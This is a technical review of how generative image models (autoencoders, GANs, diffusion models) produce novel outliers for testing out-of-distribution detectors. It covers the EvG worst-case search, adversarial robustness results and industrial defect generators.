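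This ability has limits. Yoon, Noh and Park's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 reconstructed random static worse than any photograph it was compared with (an AUROC of 1). Training can also suppress the ability. Their modified autoencoder repeatedly generates inputs that it reconstructs well and trains to reconstruct them less well, while still learning to reconstruct the real data. In the missing-digit test, this raised the average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.955. Ordinary autoencoders seem able to reproduce unseen digits partly because their loss doesn't penalize it.

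### Limited capacity

In the three-number example, as with images, a code as long as the input would not restrict the outputs. With a two-number code, the autoencoder has to use the fact that every outlier's third number is 1, so every new output also has 1 as its third number.

With a code of one number, the autoencoder can no longer reproduce all three outliers. The line that fits them best is (4/3 + t, 4/3 − t, 1), and its closest point to (2, 2, 1) is (4/3, 4/3, 1). Even reconstructing a known outlier now produces a new input, but only because the reconstruction is inaccurate.

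Yoon, Noh and Park varied the code from 2 to 256 numbers and tried to detect the digit 9, which was left out of training. AUROC was highest, at 0.825, with a code of 8 numbers, and fell to 0.506 with 64. The larger code made the decoder better at producing a digit it had never seen, so the experiments don't show that a tighter limit generally produces more novelty. The researchers suspect that a large code lets the network represent parts of a digit separately, which makes them easier to recombine. A code of two numbers also gave a fairly low AUROC, 0.626, perhaps because it reconstructed every digit badly.

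Network size may matter even less for recombination. Zhao and colleagues compared GANs with 3 million to 24 million parameters on the discs, and all generated almost the same share of new combinations.

Capacity more clearly affects whether a model copies whole images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed near-duplicates from the CelebA faces and divided the rest into two sets with no images in common. They trained a diffusion model on each set, started both models from the same noise, and compared the results. They repeated this with sets of 1 to 100,000 images.

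When trained on up to 100 faces, each model produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the results resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two models usually produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces didn't resemble anything in either training set. Occasionally, though, the same noise led to two different faces. Since the models had no training images in common, they must have learned something about faces in general.

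The network had 7.6 million parameters, and each image was 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 pixels. A thousand images contain 6.4 million pixels and 100,000 contain 640 million, so the model stopped copying roughly where pixels outnumbered parameters. That may be a coincidence, because a parameter doesn't simply store a pixel. But the network could not have stored 100,000 faces pixel by pixel. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found that larger images required more training data, even when they enlarged the network to match.

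### Architecture and locality

Limited capacity cannot explain why a model that fails to store its data produces sensible new images rather than incoherent ones. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute this behavior in diffusion models to the architecture. They begin by asking what a diffusion model would do if it achieved its training objective perfectly.

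The model has to estimate a clean image from a noisy one. Suppose the training images are x₁, …, x_N and the noise has standard deviation σ. Leaving out a rescaling step, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error for a noisy image x is the weighted average

Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Each weight is the probability that x is a noisy version of that training image. If the training images are just two numbers, −1 and 1, and x is 0.2, the weight on 1 is about 60% when σ is 1 and more than 99.99% when σ is 0.2. As the model removes noise, x moves towards the more probable training image, which raises that image's weight and so pulls x closer, until x is an exact copy. A diffusion model that reached the training optimum could therefore produce nothing new, and any novelty comes from the network's failure to reach it.

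Kamb and Ganguli identify two properties of convolutional networks that prevent them from learning the ideal score function, which would only reproduce the training data. One is locality, which means that the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around that pixel. The other is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way.

Under equivariance alone, the best possible network behaves as if the training set also contained every shifted version of each image, so it produces only shifted copies. Locality has a greater effect. The formula still holds, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on how well its neighbourhood matches the same region of each training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore come to match different training images. With both properties, a patch can also come from a different position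 in the training image.

The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. If 16 regions could each follow any of 1,000 training images, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible mosaics, but neighbouring regions have to match, which rules out most of them.

The theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave a trained network and their formula the same starting noise and compared the outputs. They first had to calibrate the neighbourhood size at each stage of noise removal. They measured r², the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula accounted for. For the best-predicted architecture, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 across four image collections. For networks with self-attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. These layers seem to help assemble the patches into coherent objects.

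Locality also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. If distant regions settle separately late in the process, the network has no way to control the total number. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in GANs and VAEs. When every training image contained six dots, the generated images contained between four and nine.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested the role of locality by rearranging the pixels of 100,000 face images in the same random way. Removing noise from these images is no harder in principle, because an ideal network could undo the rearrangement first. Yet a network trained on them removed noise much less accurately than one trained on normal faces, so this type of network evidently relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

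A network's architecture can also introduce variation that the training data lack. In another experiment, the training images showed a plain disc and varied only in the disc's horizontal and vertical position, its size, and the brightness of the disc and the background. An ideal network would remove all other variation as noise, but the trained network kept some wavy patterns along the disc's edge and in the background. If a generator leaves similar traces in its images, a detector might respond to those traces rather than the content.

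The findings about locality may not apply to other generators, or even to all diffusion models. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the idea that convolutional diffusion networks favour wavy patterns but reports that transformers don't appear to. In the decoders that Yoon, Noh and Park used, every pixel depends on the whole code, so distant regions aren't independent in the way the theory requires. Locality also isn't necessary for recombination, because Zhao and colleagues also found new combinations in GANs and VAEs built without convolutional layers.

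The argument that a perfect model must copy its training data is also specific to diffusion models. An autoencoder can reconstruct its training data perfectly and still produce new inputs from other codes, as the linear decoder does.

### Copying and how to detect it

Collections of known outliers are often small, which makes copying more likely. The diffusion models copied training images when trained on 100 faces or fewer, and GANs and VAEs repeated their training combinations when there were only 10 to 20. Repeating a combination is different from copying an image, because a model can reproduce a combination of size, position and colour without copying any particular image. The number of images at which copying stops depends on the architecture and on the size and content of the images, so 1,000 is not a general threshold.

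The usual check for copying is to find the training image nearest to each generated one. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured nearness by cosine similarity, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the images' magnitudes. Identical images score 1. The measure reliably finds exact copies but can miss slightly altered ones. For example, if an image has vertical stripes one pixel wide with values alternating between 1 and 0, shifting it sideways by one pixel lowers its similarity to the original from 1 to 0, though a person would see the same picture.

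Mosaics of training images are harder to detect. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a model on 100 photographs of bedrooms, it generated mosaics of them. Suppose a mosaic takes each quarter from a different image, the quarters contribute equally to the similarity score, and unrelated regions have no similarity. Its similarity to each source is then only 0.25, so a check that compares whole images would probably classify it as new. An evaluator could compare patches instead, but if Kamb and Ganguli are right, even the most original output of a local diffusion model consists of training patches. The evaluator would then have to decide how large a copied region can be before the image stops being useful as a new test.

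A similarity score also needs a baseline, because two different house numbers can look very alike. Kadkhodaie and colleagues report one such baseline, the similarity between real images in separate sets. If generated images are much closer to the training set than real images left out of training are, the generator is probably copying.

The experiment with two models suggests another check, one that needs no threshold for similarity to the training data. An evaluator could divide the known outliers into two sets, train a diffusion model on each, and start both models from the same noise. If they produce the same new image, neither can have copied it from images used to train only one of them. The check requires twice as many outliers, so it is least practical for small collections. It also wouldn't work directly for GANs or autoencoders, because two separately trained generators may map the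 same code to entirely different images.

How long training lasts may matter too. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes the absence of copying to implicit regularisation, a restraint that comes from the training process rather than an added penalty. Developers often stop training when the error on held-out images is lowest, because they assume the model generalises best then. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found that this may be too late to avoid some copying. During part of training, generated samples were already moving unusually close to the training data while the error on held-out data was still falling.

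The proposed explanation is that a network first learns coarse structure, which hardly depends on the particular training examples, and later learns fine details, which individual examples influence more. An evaluator who wants new outliers might therefore do better with a version of the model saved earlier in training, though its outputs would be somewhat less detailed. The finding concerns diffusion models, and GANs have no equivalent held-out error to monitor.

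### New examples of the same kind

Even a generator that never copies may produce only one kind of outlier. In the linear example, the third number of every output is 1, whatever the first two are, so no choice of codes would reveal that a detector fails on (1, 1, 2). Similarly, a generator trained on house numbers could produce unlimited new digits, colours and typefaces without producing an image of a face.

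In the experiment with two sets of faces, the models agreed because both had learned the distribution that their training images came from. A second generator trained on more images from the same source would therefore add little for an evaluator who already has a large collection of house numbers. To test a detector on faces, the evaluator would need known outliers that include faces.

A generator also doesn't necessarily cover its own kind of outlier in the right proportions. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared how often attributes occurred in training images and in generated ones, using collections of faces and fashion photographs. The frequencies shifted, more for BigGAN (a large GAN) and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models, even when standard measures of image quality were similar. The version of a model with the best image quality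 didn't always have the smallest shift.

Such shifts can change a detector's AUROC without any change in the detector. Suppose a detector ranks dark house numbers correctly against inliers 99% of the time and pale ones 79% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.89 on the known outliers if half of them are pale, but 0.85 on the generated house numbers if 70% of them are pale.

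## A GAN trained on house numbers and faces: Evaluation via Generation

An evaluator who searches for a detector's worst failure, instead of averaging over random samples, doesn't need a generator that produces each kind of outlier in the right proportion. Yoon and colleagues (2022) run such a search, mainly with GANs trained on known outliers, and call the method Evaluation via Generation (EvG).

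### The generators

The inliers are CIFAR-10 photographs, and the known outliers are house numbers from SVHN and faces from CelebA. The researchers trained a separate StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN design, on each outlier dataset. They cropped the faces to the central 140 by 140 pixels and shrank them to 32 by 32, the size of CIFAR-10 images. Training took 24 hours on two graphics cards.

The 64-number codes lie on a unit sphere, so only their direction matters. The researchers consider images generated from random codes almost indistinguishable from real ones. They report no quality score and don't compare the generated images with the nearest training images, so the GAN may be copying, although both datasets are large.

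EvG can also work without a trained generator, by altering one real outlier at a time. The affine version rotates an image by up to 45 degrees, shifts it by up to 10 pixels, and rescales and slants it. The colour version adjusts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Each real image has its own small outlier space, with five dimensions in the affine version and four in the colour version, so a search that starts from one house number can only produce altered versions of it. The GAN has a single space for the whole dataset, and every search can reach any image in that space.

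### From a search to a probability distribution

The goal is to find the code z in the latent domain with the lowest score f(g(z)). Yoon and colleagues assume that the evaluator can see a detector's scores but not its internal workings, so the method applies to any detector.

The simplest search tries small changes to the code and keeps those that lower the score. It stops at the first code that no small change improves, even if much lower scores exist elsewhere. In a test with affine transformations, coordinate descent, which adjusts one number at a time, got stuck this way.

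EvG instead draws codes from a probability distribution that favours low scores:

p(z) = exp(−f(g(z))/T) / C.

C is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and T is a positive number called the temperature. For two codes a and b, the ratio of their densities is

p(a)/p(b) = exp((f(g(b)) − f(g(a)))/T).

If code a scores 1 and code b scores 3, a is about 7.4 times as likely as b when T is 1, and about 485 million times as likely when T is 0.1. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability concentrates around the lowest-scoring codes, and drawing a sample becomes the same as finding the worst case.

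Calculating C would require the score of every code on the sphere. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method, gets around this by moving from code to code in a chain:

1. Start from a random code.
2. Add normally distributed noise to get a proposed code.
3. Generate the proposed code's image and run the detector on it.
4. Move to the proposed code with a probability A that depends on the two scores, or else stay put.
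5. Return to step 2.

The right choice of A follows from a condition called detailed balance. Once the chain has settled into the distribution p, it should move from a to b as often as from b to a. If the noise is as likely to propose b from a as a from b, this means

p(a) A(a→b) = p(b) A(b→a).

Setting A(a→b) = min(1, p(b)/p(a)) satisfies the condition, because both sides then equal the smaller of p(a) and p(b). The unknown C cancels in the ratio, which leaves

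A = min(1, exp((f(old) − f(new))/T)),

where f(old) and f(new) are the detector's scores for the current and proposed images. With T = 1, the chain always accepts a lower score. It accepts a score that is 0.5 higher 61% of the time and one that is 2 higher 14% of the time. These occasional moves in the wrong direction let it leave a local minimum.

The paper's appendix prints this formula with the opposite sign, as min(1, exp((E(new) − E(old))/T)). The main text uses the detector score as the energy E, so the printed rule would always accept moves towards more obvious outliers, which is the opposite of EvG's purpose. The formula is correct if E is the negative of the score. The sign is probably a misprint, because the search reached lower scores than coordinate descent in the affine test.

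The appendix keeps each chain's final image instead of the lowest-scoring one, which could also change the results considerably. If 1% of the images that a chain visits fool the detector, the final image has a 1% chance of fooling it, but the lowest-scoring of 200 independent visits has an 87% chance. The main text keeps the lowest-scoring image, which fits a worst-case search, and the published results presumably follow that rule.

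### How thorough the search is

Detectors score on different scales, so Yoon and colleagues first rescale each detector's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on held-out inliers. They set T to 1 and the standard deviation of the proposal noise to 0.1, and run 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps each, which generates 10 million images for each detector and generator. At the speeds they measured, scoring them all on one graphics card would take about half an hour with the fastest detectors and three days with CSI, the slowest.

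If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the code's 64 numbers, its typical length is 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, which is large compared with the sphere's radius of 1. The proposed code must then be returned to the sphere, presumably by rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling keeps the proposals symmetric, because the chance of proposing b from a depends only on the angle between them. A typical proposal then turns the code by about 38 degrees, while two codes chosen at random are about 90 degrees apart. Jumps this long help the chain cross the sphere but make it bad at refining a promising image.

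The temperature is also rather high for a worst-case search. Suppose the images that fool a detector come from one-millionth of the sphere. Once the chain has converged, it would spend half its time there only if those images scored about 13.8 lower than the rest, since e^13.8 is about a million. With a smaller difference, the chain spends most of its time elsewhere and may visit the worst images only briefly.

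The same settings therefore make the search stronger for some detectors than for others. If a detector gives typical outliers scores 20 standard deviations above the inlier average, the acceptance rule guides the chain strongly towards lower scores. Scores based on a classifier's highest class probability have a limited range. With ten classes, this probability lies between 0.1 and 1, so if its standard deviation on inliers is 0.1, no two images' scores can differ by more than 9 after rescaling. Part of the difference between two detectors' results may come from how easy their scores are to search.

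### What the search found

Yoon and colleagues first ran EvG on Glow, PixelCNN++ and an autoencoder, and the search found the blurry, nearly uniform images that these detectors are known to accept.

The main comparison covers eleven detectors with an AUROC above 0.9 on SVHN (ten according to the text, but the results list eleven). Six are classifiers trained with extra outliers. The simplest, OE, learns to give low confidence on them, while CEDA, ACET, GOOD, ATOM and ROWL add defences against altered images. CSI and SSD use features from self-supervised learning, which needs no class labels. MD is the Mahalanobis detector, SNGP is a classifier designed to keep track of distances between inputs, and NAE is the modified autoencoder of Yoon, Noh and Park.

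Besides AUROC, the comparison uses MinRank, the number of the 10,000 inliers (CIFAR-10 test images) that score lower than the lowest-scoring outlier found. A perfect detector has a MinRank of 10,000. If MinRank is 0, the detector scores that outlier as more ordinary than every inlier. To catch the outlier, the detector would have to flag about 10,000 − MinRank inliers as well.

The first number in each table cell is for real test images, and the second is for the GAN images that the search found. Each MinRank from the search is an average over five runs of 1,000 chains.

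| Detector | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, faces | MinRank, house numbers | MinRank, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 → 0.893 | 0.890 → 0.484 | 8,208 → 6,866 | 3,727 → 3,225 |
| ROWL | 0.997 → 0.659 | 0.991 → 0.559 | 5,213 → 260 | 2,454 → 644 |
| OE | 0.997 → 0.620 | 0.992 → 0.736 | 5,636 → 1,774 | 5,217 → 1,947 |
| ATOM | 0.996 → 0.616 | 0.998 → 0.771 | 6,203 → 1,522 | 7,517 → 1,240 |
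| SNGP | 0.994 → 0.488 | 0.882 → 0.145 | 2,427 → 0 | 8 → 13 |
| MD | 0.993 → 0.169 | 0.796 → 0.046 | 69 → 2 | 5 → 1 |
| SSD | 0.989 → 0.479 | 0.780 → 0.288 | 4,133 → 691 | 2,335 → 1,211 |
| CEDA | 0.987 → 0.435 | 0.981 → 0.636 | 3,348 → 0 | 3,200 → 0 |
| ACET | 0.966 → 0.425 | 0.986 → 0.631 | 3,414 → 1,304 | 4,845 → 2,917 |
| GOOD | 0.943 → 0.515 | 0.939 → 0.570 | 2,141 → 1,609 | 3,558 → 1,720 |
| NAE | 0.935 → 0.005 | 0.874 → 0.098 | 11 → 0 | 616 → 39 |

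The search separates detectors that score almost the same on the standard test. Six detectors had AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.998 on real house numbers, but ranged from 0.169 to 0.893 after the search. The ranking also depends on the generator. CSI was easily the best on generated house numbers, but all six classifiers trained with extra outliers did better than CSI on generated faces.

MinRank measures the share of inliers a detector would have to flag to catch the lowest-scoring outlier. For CSI, this is about 31% with generated house numbers, compared with 18% with real ones. For CEDA and SNGP, no useful threshold would catch every generated house number, because the lowest-scoring one scored below all 10,000 inliers in every run.

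MinRank also shows that the detectors already failed on some real test images. At the common threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, a detector accepts any outlier with a rank below about 9,500. Every detector in the table therefore accepted at least one real house number and one real face, even where the AUROC was 0.998.

An evaluator can't assume that a detector that withstands one way of altering outliers will withstand others. The researchers also attacked real house numbers by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. This barely affected ATOM, whose AUROC stayed at 0.992, although the GAN search reduced it to 0.616. The pixel attack hurt CSI more than the GAN search did, with an AUROC of 0.630 against 0.893. CSI coped well with the affine and colour changes (0.940 and 0.992), probably because its training uses similar transformations. The AUROCs of GOOD, ACET and CEDA, which were trained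 to be robust to pixel changes, fell to between 0.565 and 0.753 under affine changes.

### Where the search falls short

If every chain found the worst image in the outlier space, they would all end with the same score, and AUROC would equal MinRank divided by 10,000. For OE on house numbers, that would be about 0.18, far below the reported 0.620. Most chains evidently did not get close to the worst image that any chain found. Longer chains would probably have lowered AUROC further, so the reported figure depends on how long the search ran as well as on the detector.

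Even running 1,000 chains doesn't reliably find the worst case. ROWL's MinRank on house numbers averaged 260 with a standard error of 179, so it varied widely between runs. With SNGP, the search did no better than the existing test set. The worst real face had a rank of 8, while the worst generated face averaged 13. Either the GAN couldn't produce a face like the real one, or the search missed it in two million attempts per run. A detector's true worst case in the outlier space can therefore be worse than its reported MinRank, but it can't be better if the images found really are outliers.

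### What the failures look like

Several detectors had blind spots. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. ACET tended to accept faces with a particular expression, and SSD repeatedly accepted photos of white women with blond hair.

These descriptions come from looking at the worst images, and nobody tested most of the suspected causes. SSD might respond to the hair, to the background that usually accompanies it, or to an artefact in the generated images. The colour explanation for the Mahalanobis detector has better support. When the researchers changed only the colours of real images, its AUROC fell to 0.484 on house numbers and 0.064 on faces, the lowest of the eleven detectors on both. A similar test for SSD could change only the hair colour in real photographs.

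Yoon and colleagues also checked whether images that fool one detector fool the others. NAE and the Mahalanobis detector accepted many images found by searches against other detectors. Failures also carried over between similar designs, such as the self-supervised detectors SSD and CSI, or the classifiers GOOD, ACET, CEDA and OE. OE and CSI, which work very differently, each detected the other's worst-case outliers.

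The experiment doesn't establish that combining OE and CSI would solve the problem, because each search targeted only one of them. A search against the combined score might find images that fool both.

### Noise from a generator of realistic images

Some of the images the search found looked like random noise. Yoon and colleagues report that this doesn't happen when they sample from the GAN in the usual way, so some codes on the sphere must produce bad images but not turn up in ordinary sampling. They found no way to prevent these noise-like images, and kept them in the results because the images were clearly not CIFAR-10 photographs.

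A search can easily find regions too small to appear in ordinary samples. Suppose the noise comes from one-millionth of the sphere. Someone who inspects 100 random images has a 0.01% chance of seeing any noise. A search that tries 10 million codes would hit the region about ten times even if it chose them at random. If the detector gives noise a low score, the acceptance rule makes further hits more likely.

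The argument for using a GAN was that it produces outliers a camera could plausibly capture. Accepting noise is still an error for a detector that should recognise CIFAR-10 photographs, but it isn't the error EvG is meant to reveal. The paper doesn't report how many of the 5,000 images for each detector were noise, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in AUROC those images explain. Results with and without them would have shown this.

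The same problem occurs in research on fooling classifiers. *AdvDiff* (2023) argues that some apparently successful images from GAN-based attacks should count as failures because of their poor visual quality. It proposes diffusion models instead. These build an image over many steps, so an attacker can make many small adjustments rather than one large change to the code.

### Rare failures can produce a low AUROC

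The AUROC figures for real and searched images are not directly comparable. The first is an average over unselected images, while the second uses only the lowest-scoring image from each chain. Suppose a detector accepts one generated image in a thousand. The chance of at least one failure in 2,000 independent draws is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of generated images, but an evaluator who kept only the worst image from each batch of 2,000 would find a failure 86% of the time.

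The effect on AUROC can be calculated in the same way. For an inlier with score s, let q(s) be the share of random generated images that score lower. AUROC on random images is the average of 1 − q(s) over all inliers. If the evaluator keeps the lowest-scoring of n independent images, AUROC becomes the average of

(1 − q(s))^n.

If q is 0.001 for every inlier and n is 2,000, AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.135 through selection alone.

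The average of an nth power is never smaller than the nth power of the average, so the AUROC on random images can be at most the nth root of the AUROC after selection. For NAE's 0.005 on house numbers, this limit is 0.997, which is higher than its AUROC of 0.935 on real house numbers. NAE could therefore detect random GAN images almost perfectly and still score 0.005 after selection, though the published figure doesn't show whether it does.

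Successive images in a chain are related, so 2,000 steps give fewer than 2,000 independent chances to find a failure. But the acceptance rule steers the chain towards low scores, so the chain can find failures much rarer than one in a thousand.

The MinRank figures give a better idea of how much selection matters, because they allow the worst real images to be selected too. OE's worst real house number had a rank of 5,636, which would give an AUROC of 0.564 if it were the only outlier in the test. The GAN images from the search had an AUROC of 0.620, so on average OE detected them more easily than that real image. The same holds for all eleven detectors on faces and for ten of the eleven on house numbers. The exception is ATOM, where the two figures are almost equal (0.616 and 0.620). The large falls in AUROC therefore don't by themselves show that the GAN produced anything harder to detect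 than the hardest images already in the test set.

Comparing the worst real image with the worst generated one is fairer, and it supports EvG more strongly. The generated image had a lower rank in 21 of the 22 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. ROWL's, for example, fell from 5,213 to 260. But each run examined two million generated images, while SVHN's test set has 26,032. With at least 77 times as many images, an evaluator would expect a lower minimum rank even if the extra images were ordinary photographs of house numbers. Some of the worst generated images may also be noise.

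An AUROC for random GAN images would have helped separate these explanations. The paper reports AUROC only for real test images and searched GAN images. The change from real to random GAN images would show whether the generator's new content or its artefacts made detection harder, and the further change to searched images would show the effect of selection. Adding this result would have taken almost no extra work, because every chain starts from a random code, so the 5,000 starting images were already a random sample that the detectors had scored.

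The transfer experiment partly fills the gap. The search against OE selected images that fool OE, without regard to CSI. CSI detected them, so these new house numbers and faces were not generally difficult for it. This suggests that, at least for this pair, some of the drop in performance in the main results comes from targeting each detector's particular weaknesses. The images were still not random, so the experiment cannot replace the missing column.

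Yoon and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that people still have to choose the outlier datasets. The experiments also use only one inlier dataset, small images and one trained GAN per outlier dataset.

### Later robustness tests

The eleven detectors date from 2018 to 2021. Yoon and colleagues planned to publish EvG as online software with a leaderboard and to add a detector based on the Vision Transformer, a newer type of image classifier. There is no known rerun of the protocol on newer detectors. OE, CEDA, ACET and GOOD would be difficult to retrain because they used the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, which its creators withdrew over ethical concerns. The researchers tried to train replacements on other data but couldn't match the originals' performance, so they used existing trained copies.

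Researchers have continued to test newer detectors, mostly with small changes to pixels. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that even strong detectors are vulnerable to these changes, including one based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Combining several detectors helped. Because of this work, Yoon and colleagues suspected that the Vision Transformer would also do badly in EvG.

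Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger pixel attack than the one in the EvG comparison. PGD uses the detector's internal workings to decide how to change each pixel, and they let it change each one by up to 8/255, about three times EvG's limit. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, a Vision Transformer with a Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.995 on unaltered images. This fell to 0.495 when they attacked the outliers and to 0.000 when they attacked the inliers as well.

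ATOM was the detector least affected by pixel changes in the EvG comparison, but the stronger attack on outliers lowered its AUROC from 0.983 to 0.447. Although the two tests used different outlier datasets, a difference this large makes the earlier result look like weak evidence of robustness. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose their own detector, ATD, which trains on attacked images and on outlier features from a GAN. Its AUROC was 0.862 with attacked outliers and 0.693 with both inliers and outliers attacked. ATD is an obvious candidate for a GAN-based test because it trains with generated outliers but not with searched ones.

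A detector's measured performance also depends on what the attack targets. The same researchers measured an AUROC of 0.813 for a defence called OSAD when the attack targeted the classifier's prediction, and 0.544 when it targeted the detector directly. EvG's search always targets the detector's own score.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, attacked classifiers instead. They altered inliers until the classifier mislabelled them, then checked whether 16 post-hoc detectors, which work with an already trained classifier, flagged the altered images. None did well, and only two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, could partly detect them.

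These results are weak evidence of how the same detectors would do in EvG, because a cat photograph with imperceptible noise still shows a cat. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats flagging such an image as a false alarm, so a detector could do well by one paper's standard and badly by the other's.

More recent detectors remain vulnerable to attacks on outliers. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested several post-hoc detectors with CIFAR-10 as the inliers. They used a PGD attack that changed outliers, again by up to 8/255, to make them look more like inliers. Under this attack, the highest-class-probability method had an AUROC of 0.038. fDBD, a 2024 detector that estimates how close an input is to the classifier's decision boundaries, had an AUROC of 0.179.

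Stoica and colleagues' method, ROSS, adds random noise to an input 25 times and scores each copy. It uses the median score and how much the scores vary, because outliers' scores tend to be less stable. Adding ROSS to fDBD raised its AUROC under this attack to 0.588, a large improvement but still only slightly better than chance. This result may overstate the protection, because the attack seems to have targeted the underlying score, and an attack designed for ROSS might do more damage. Stoica and colleagues leave shifts produced by generative models to future work, so even this 2026 test doesn't show how current detectors would perform against a search like EvG's.

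A rerun would also have to consider how developers train the classifier behind each detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 classifiers that shared the same architecture and training images but used different training methods. No detector was best for every classifier, even though the study didn't search for failures or attack the detectors. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard classifier, then declined slightly. The EvG comparison used one trained version of each detector, and its standard errors cover only repeated searches against that version. Retraining the detectors could change their ranking.

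## Generators of industrial defects

Yoon and colleagues trained their GANs on large collections of house numbers and faces. A factory that inspects its products by camera usually has far fewer outliers. It can take as many photographs of sound products as it likes, and these are the inliers. The outliers are photographs of the same products with a scratch, crack or other defect. Defects are rare, so the factory may have only a handful of examples of each type.

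The usual dataset is MVTec AD, which covers ten kinds of object, such as hazelnuts and screws, and five textures, such as leather. It has 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images, some of them defective (*Anomaly-Preference Image Generation*, 2026). Most products have 200 to 400 defect-free images, but most defect types have only 10 to 25 images (Duan, Hong and colleagues, *Few-Shot Defect Image Generation via Defect-Aware Feature Manipulation*, 2023). Each defective image comes with a mask that marks the defective pixels.

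Good detectors have nearly solved this test. In *SeaS*, Dai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.999 for the detector GLASS. Harder defects would therefore be useful for testing, but researchers mostly generate defects to train detectors, and only a few have used them as test data.

### Adding a defect to a generated product

A GAN trained on images of 15 cracked hazelnuts would probably just copy them. Duan and colleagues avoid this with DFMGAN. They first train a StyleGAN2 on images of defect-free hazelnuts, then freeze its 23.2 million parameters and train added modules, with 3.7 million parameters, on images of one defect type.

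The generator takes two latent codes, one for the product and one for the defect. Partway through generation, the image exists as a 64 by 64 grid of features. At each position on the grid, the added modules produce a mask value M and a change to the features, F_defect. The new features are

F = F_product + F_defect where M ≥ 0, and F = F_product elsewhere.

The remaining layers turn the grid into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The modules do not change the earlier layers because those layers determine the product's overall shape.

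DFMGAN samples a new defect by drawing both codes at random. Ignoring the added features gives the same product without the defect, so DFMGAN can also provide matched pairs, like WALDO's faces with and without glasses.

In early experiments, the defect code had almost no effect, and similar hazelnuts always received similar defects. Duan and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

‖w₁ − w₂‖ / ‖M₁ − M₂‖,

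where w₁ and w₂ are processed versions of two defect codes and M₁ and M₂ are the resulting masks for the same product. The penalty is large when different codes give nearly the same mask. It encourages defects with different positions and outlines, but does nothing directly for their colour or texture.

### Starting from a pre-trained diffusion model

Later methods start with a diffusion model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images. *AnomalyDiffusion* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves this model unchanged and learns a few vectors that take the place of words in its text prompt and describe one type of defect. The training loss counts only the defective region, so these vectors don't have to describe the rest of the product. A separate encoder turns a mask into further vectors that describe the defect's location.

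Sampling starts with a real photograph of a defect-free product and a mask, which the method can also generate. At each step of noise removal, the model's output fills the masked region, while an equally noisy version of the photograph replaces everything outside it. The resulting image shows the real product with a new defect in the masked region. Sometimes part of that region still looks defect-free, so the method increases the model's attention to those parts.

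SeaS, by Dai and colleagues, also learns from defect-free products. It fine-tunes one diffusion model per product on 60 defect-free images and a third of the defective ones. The prompt has one learned word for the product and several for each defect type. Dai and colleagues found that different words respond to different attributes of a defect, and they explain new defects as recombinations of these attributes. Sampling starts from a photograph of a defect-free product with noise added.

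DualAnoDiff comes closest to a generator trained only on outliers. In *Dual-Interrelated Diffusion Model for Few-Shot Anomaly Image Generation*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tune two linked copies of a diffusion model on an average of about eight images of defective products. One copy generates the whole product and the other generates only the defect. The copies exchange information at every step so that the two images match.

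The first version had so few training examples, and none of sound products, that it made errors in the products themselves, including incomplete bottles, pills with blurred edges and a toothbrush with two handles. Jin and colleagues reduced these errors by giving the model the background of each training image separately. Such errors would also spoil a test set, because a factory has little need to know whether its detector would notice an outlier such as a toothbrush with two handles.

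### Scores for realism and diversity

Most of these papers report the Inception Score (IS) as a measure of realism. It uses an image classifier trained on everyday categories. Let p(y|x) be the classifier's probabilities for image x, and p(y) their average over all generated images. Then

IS = exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the classifier gives every image the same probabilities, IS is 1. If it is certain about every image and divides them equally between two categories, IS is 2. The score is high when the classifier recognises each image clearly and the images cover many categories.

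The Inception Score (IS) is a strange measure for images of cracked hazelnuts. A perfect generator would produce images that the classifier labels in much the same way, so its IS would be close to 1. The score of the real defective images would provide a baseline, but Hu, Jin, Dai and their colleagues don't include it in their comparisons. Jin and colleagues also noticed that images from an older method, Defect-GAN, often contained no defect. Yet Defect-GAN's IS on leather was 2.12, higher than AnomalyDiffusion's 1.94 or DualAnoDiff's 1.91.

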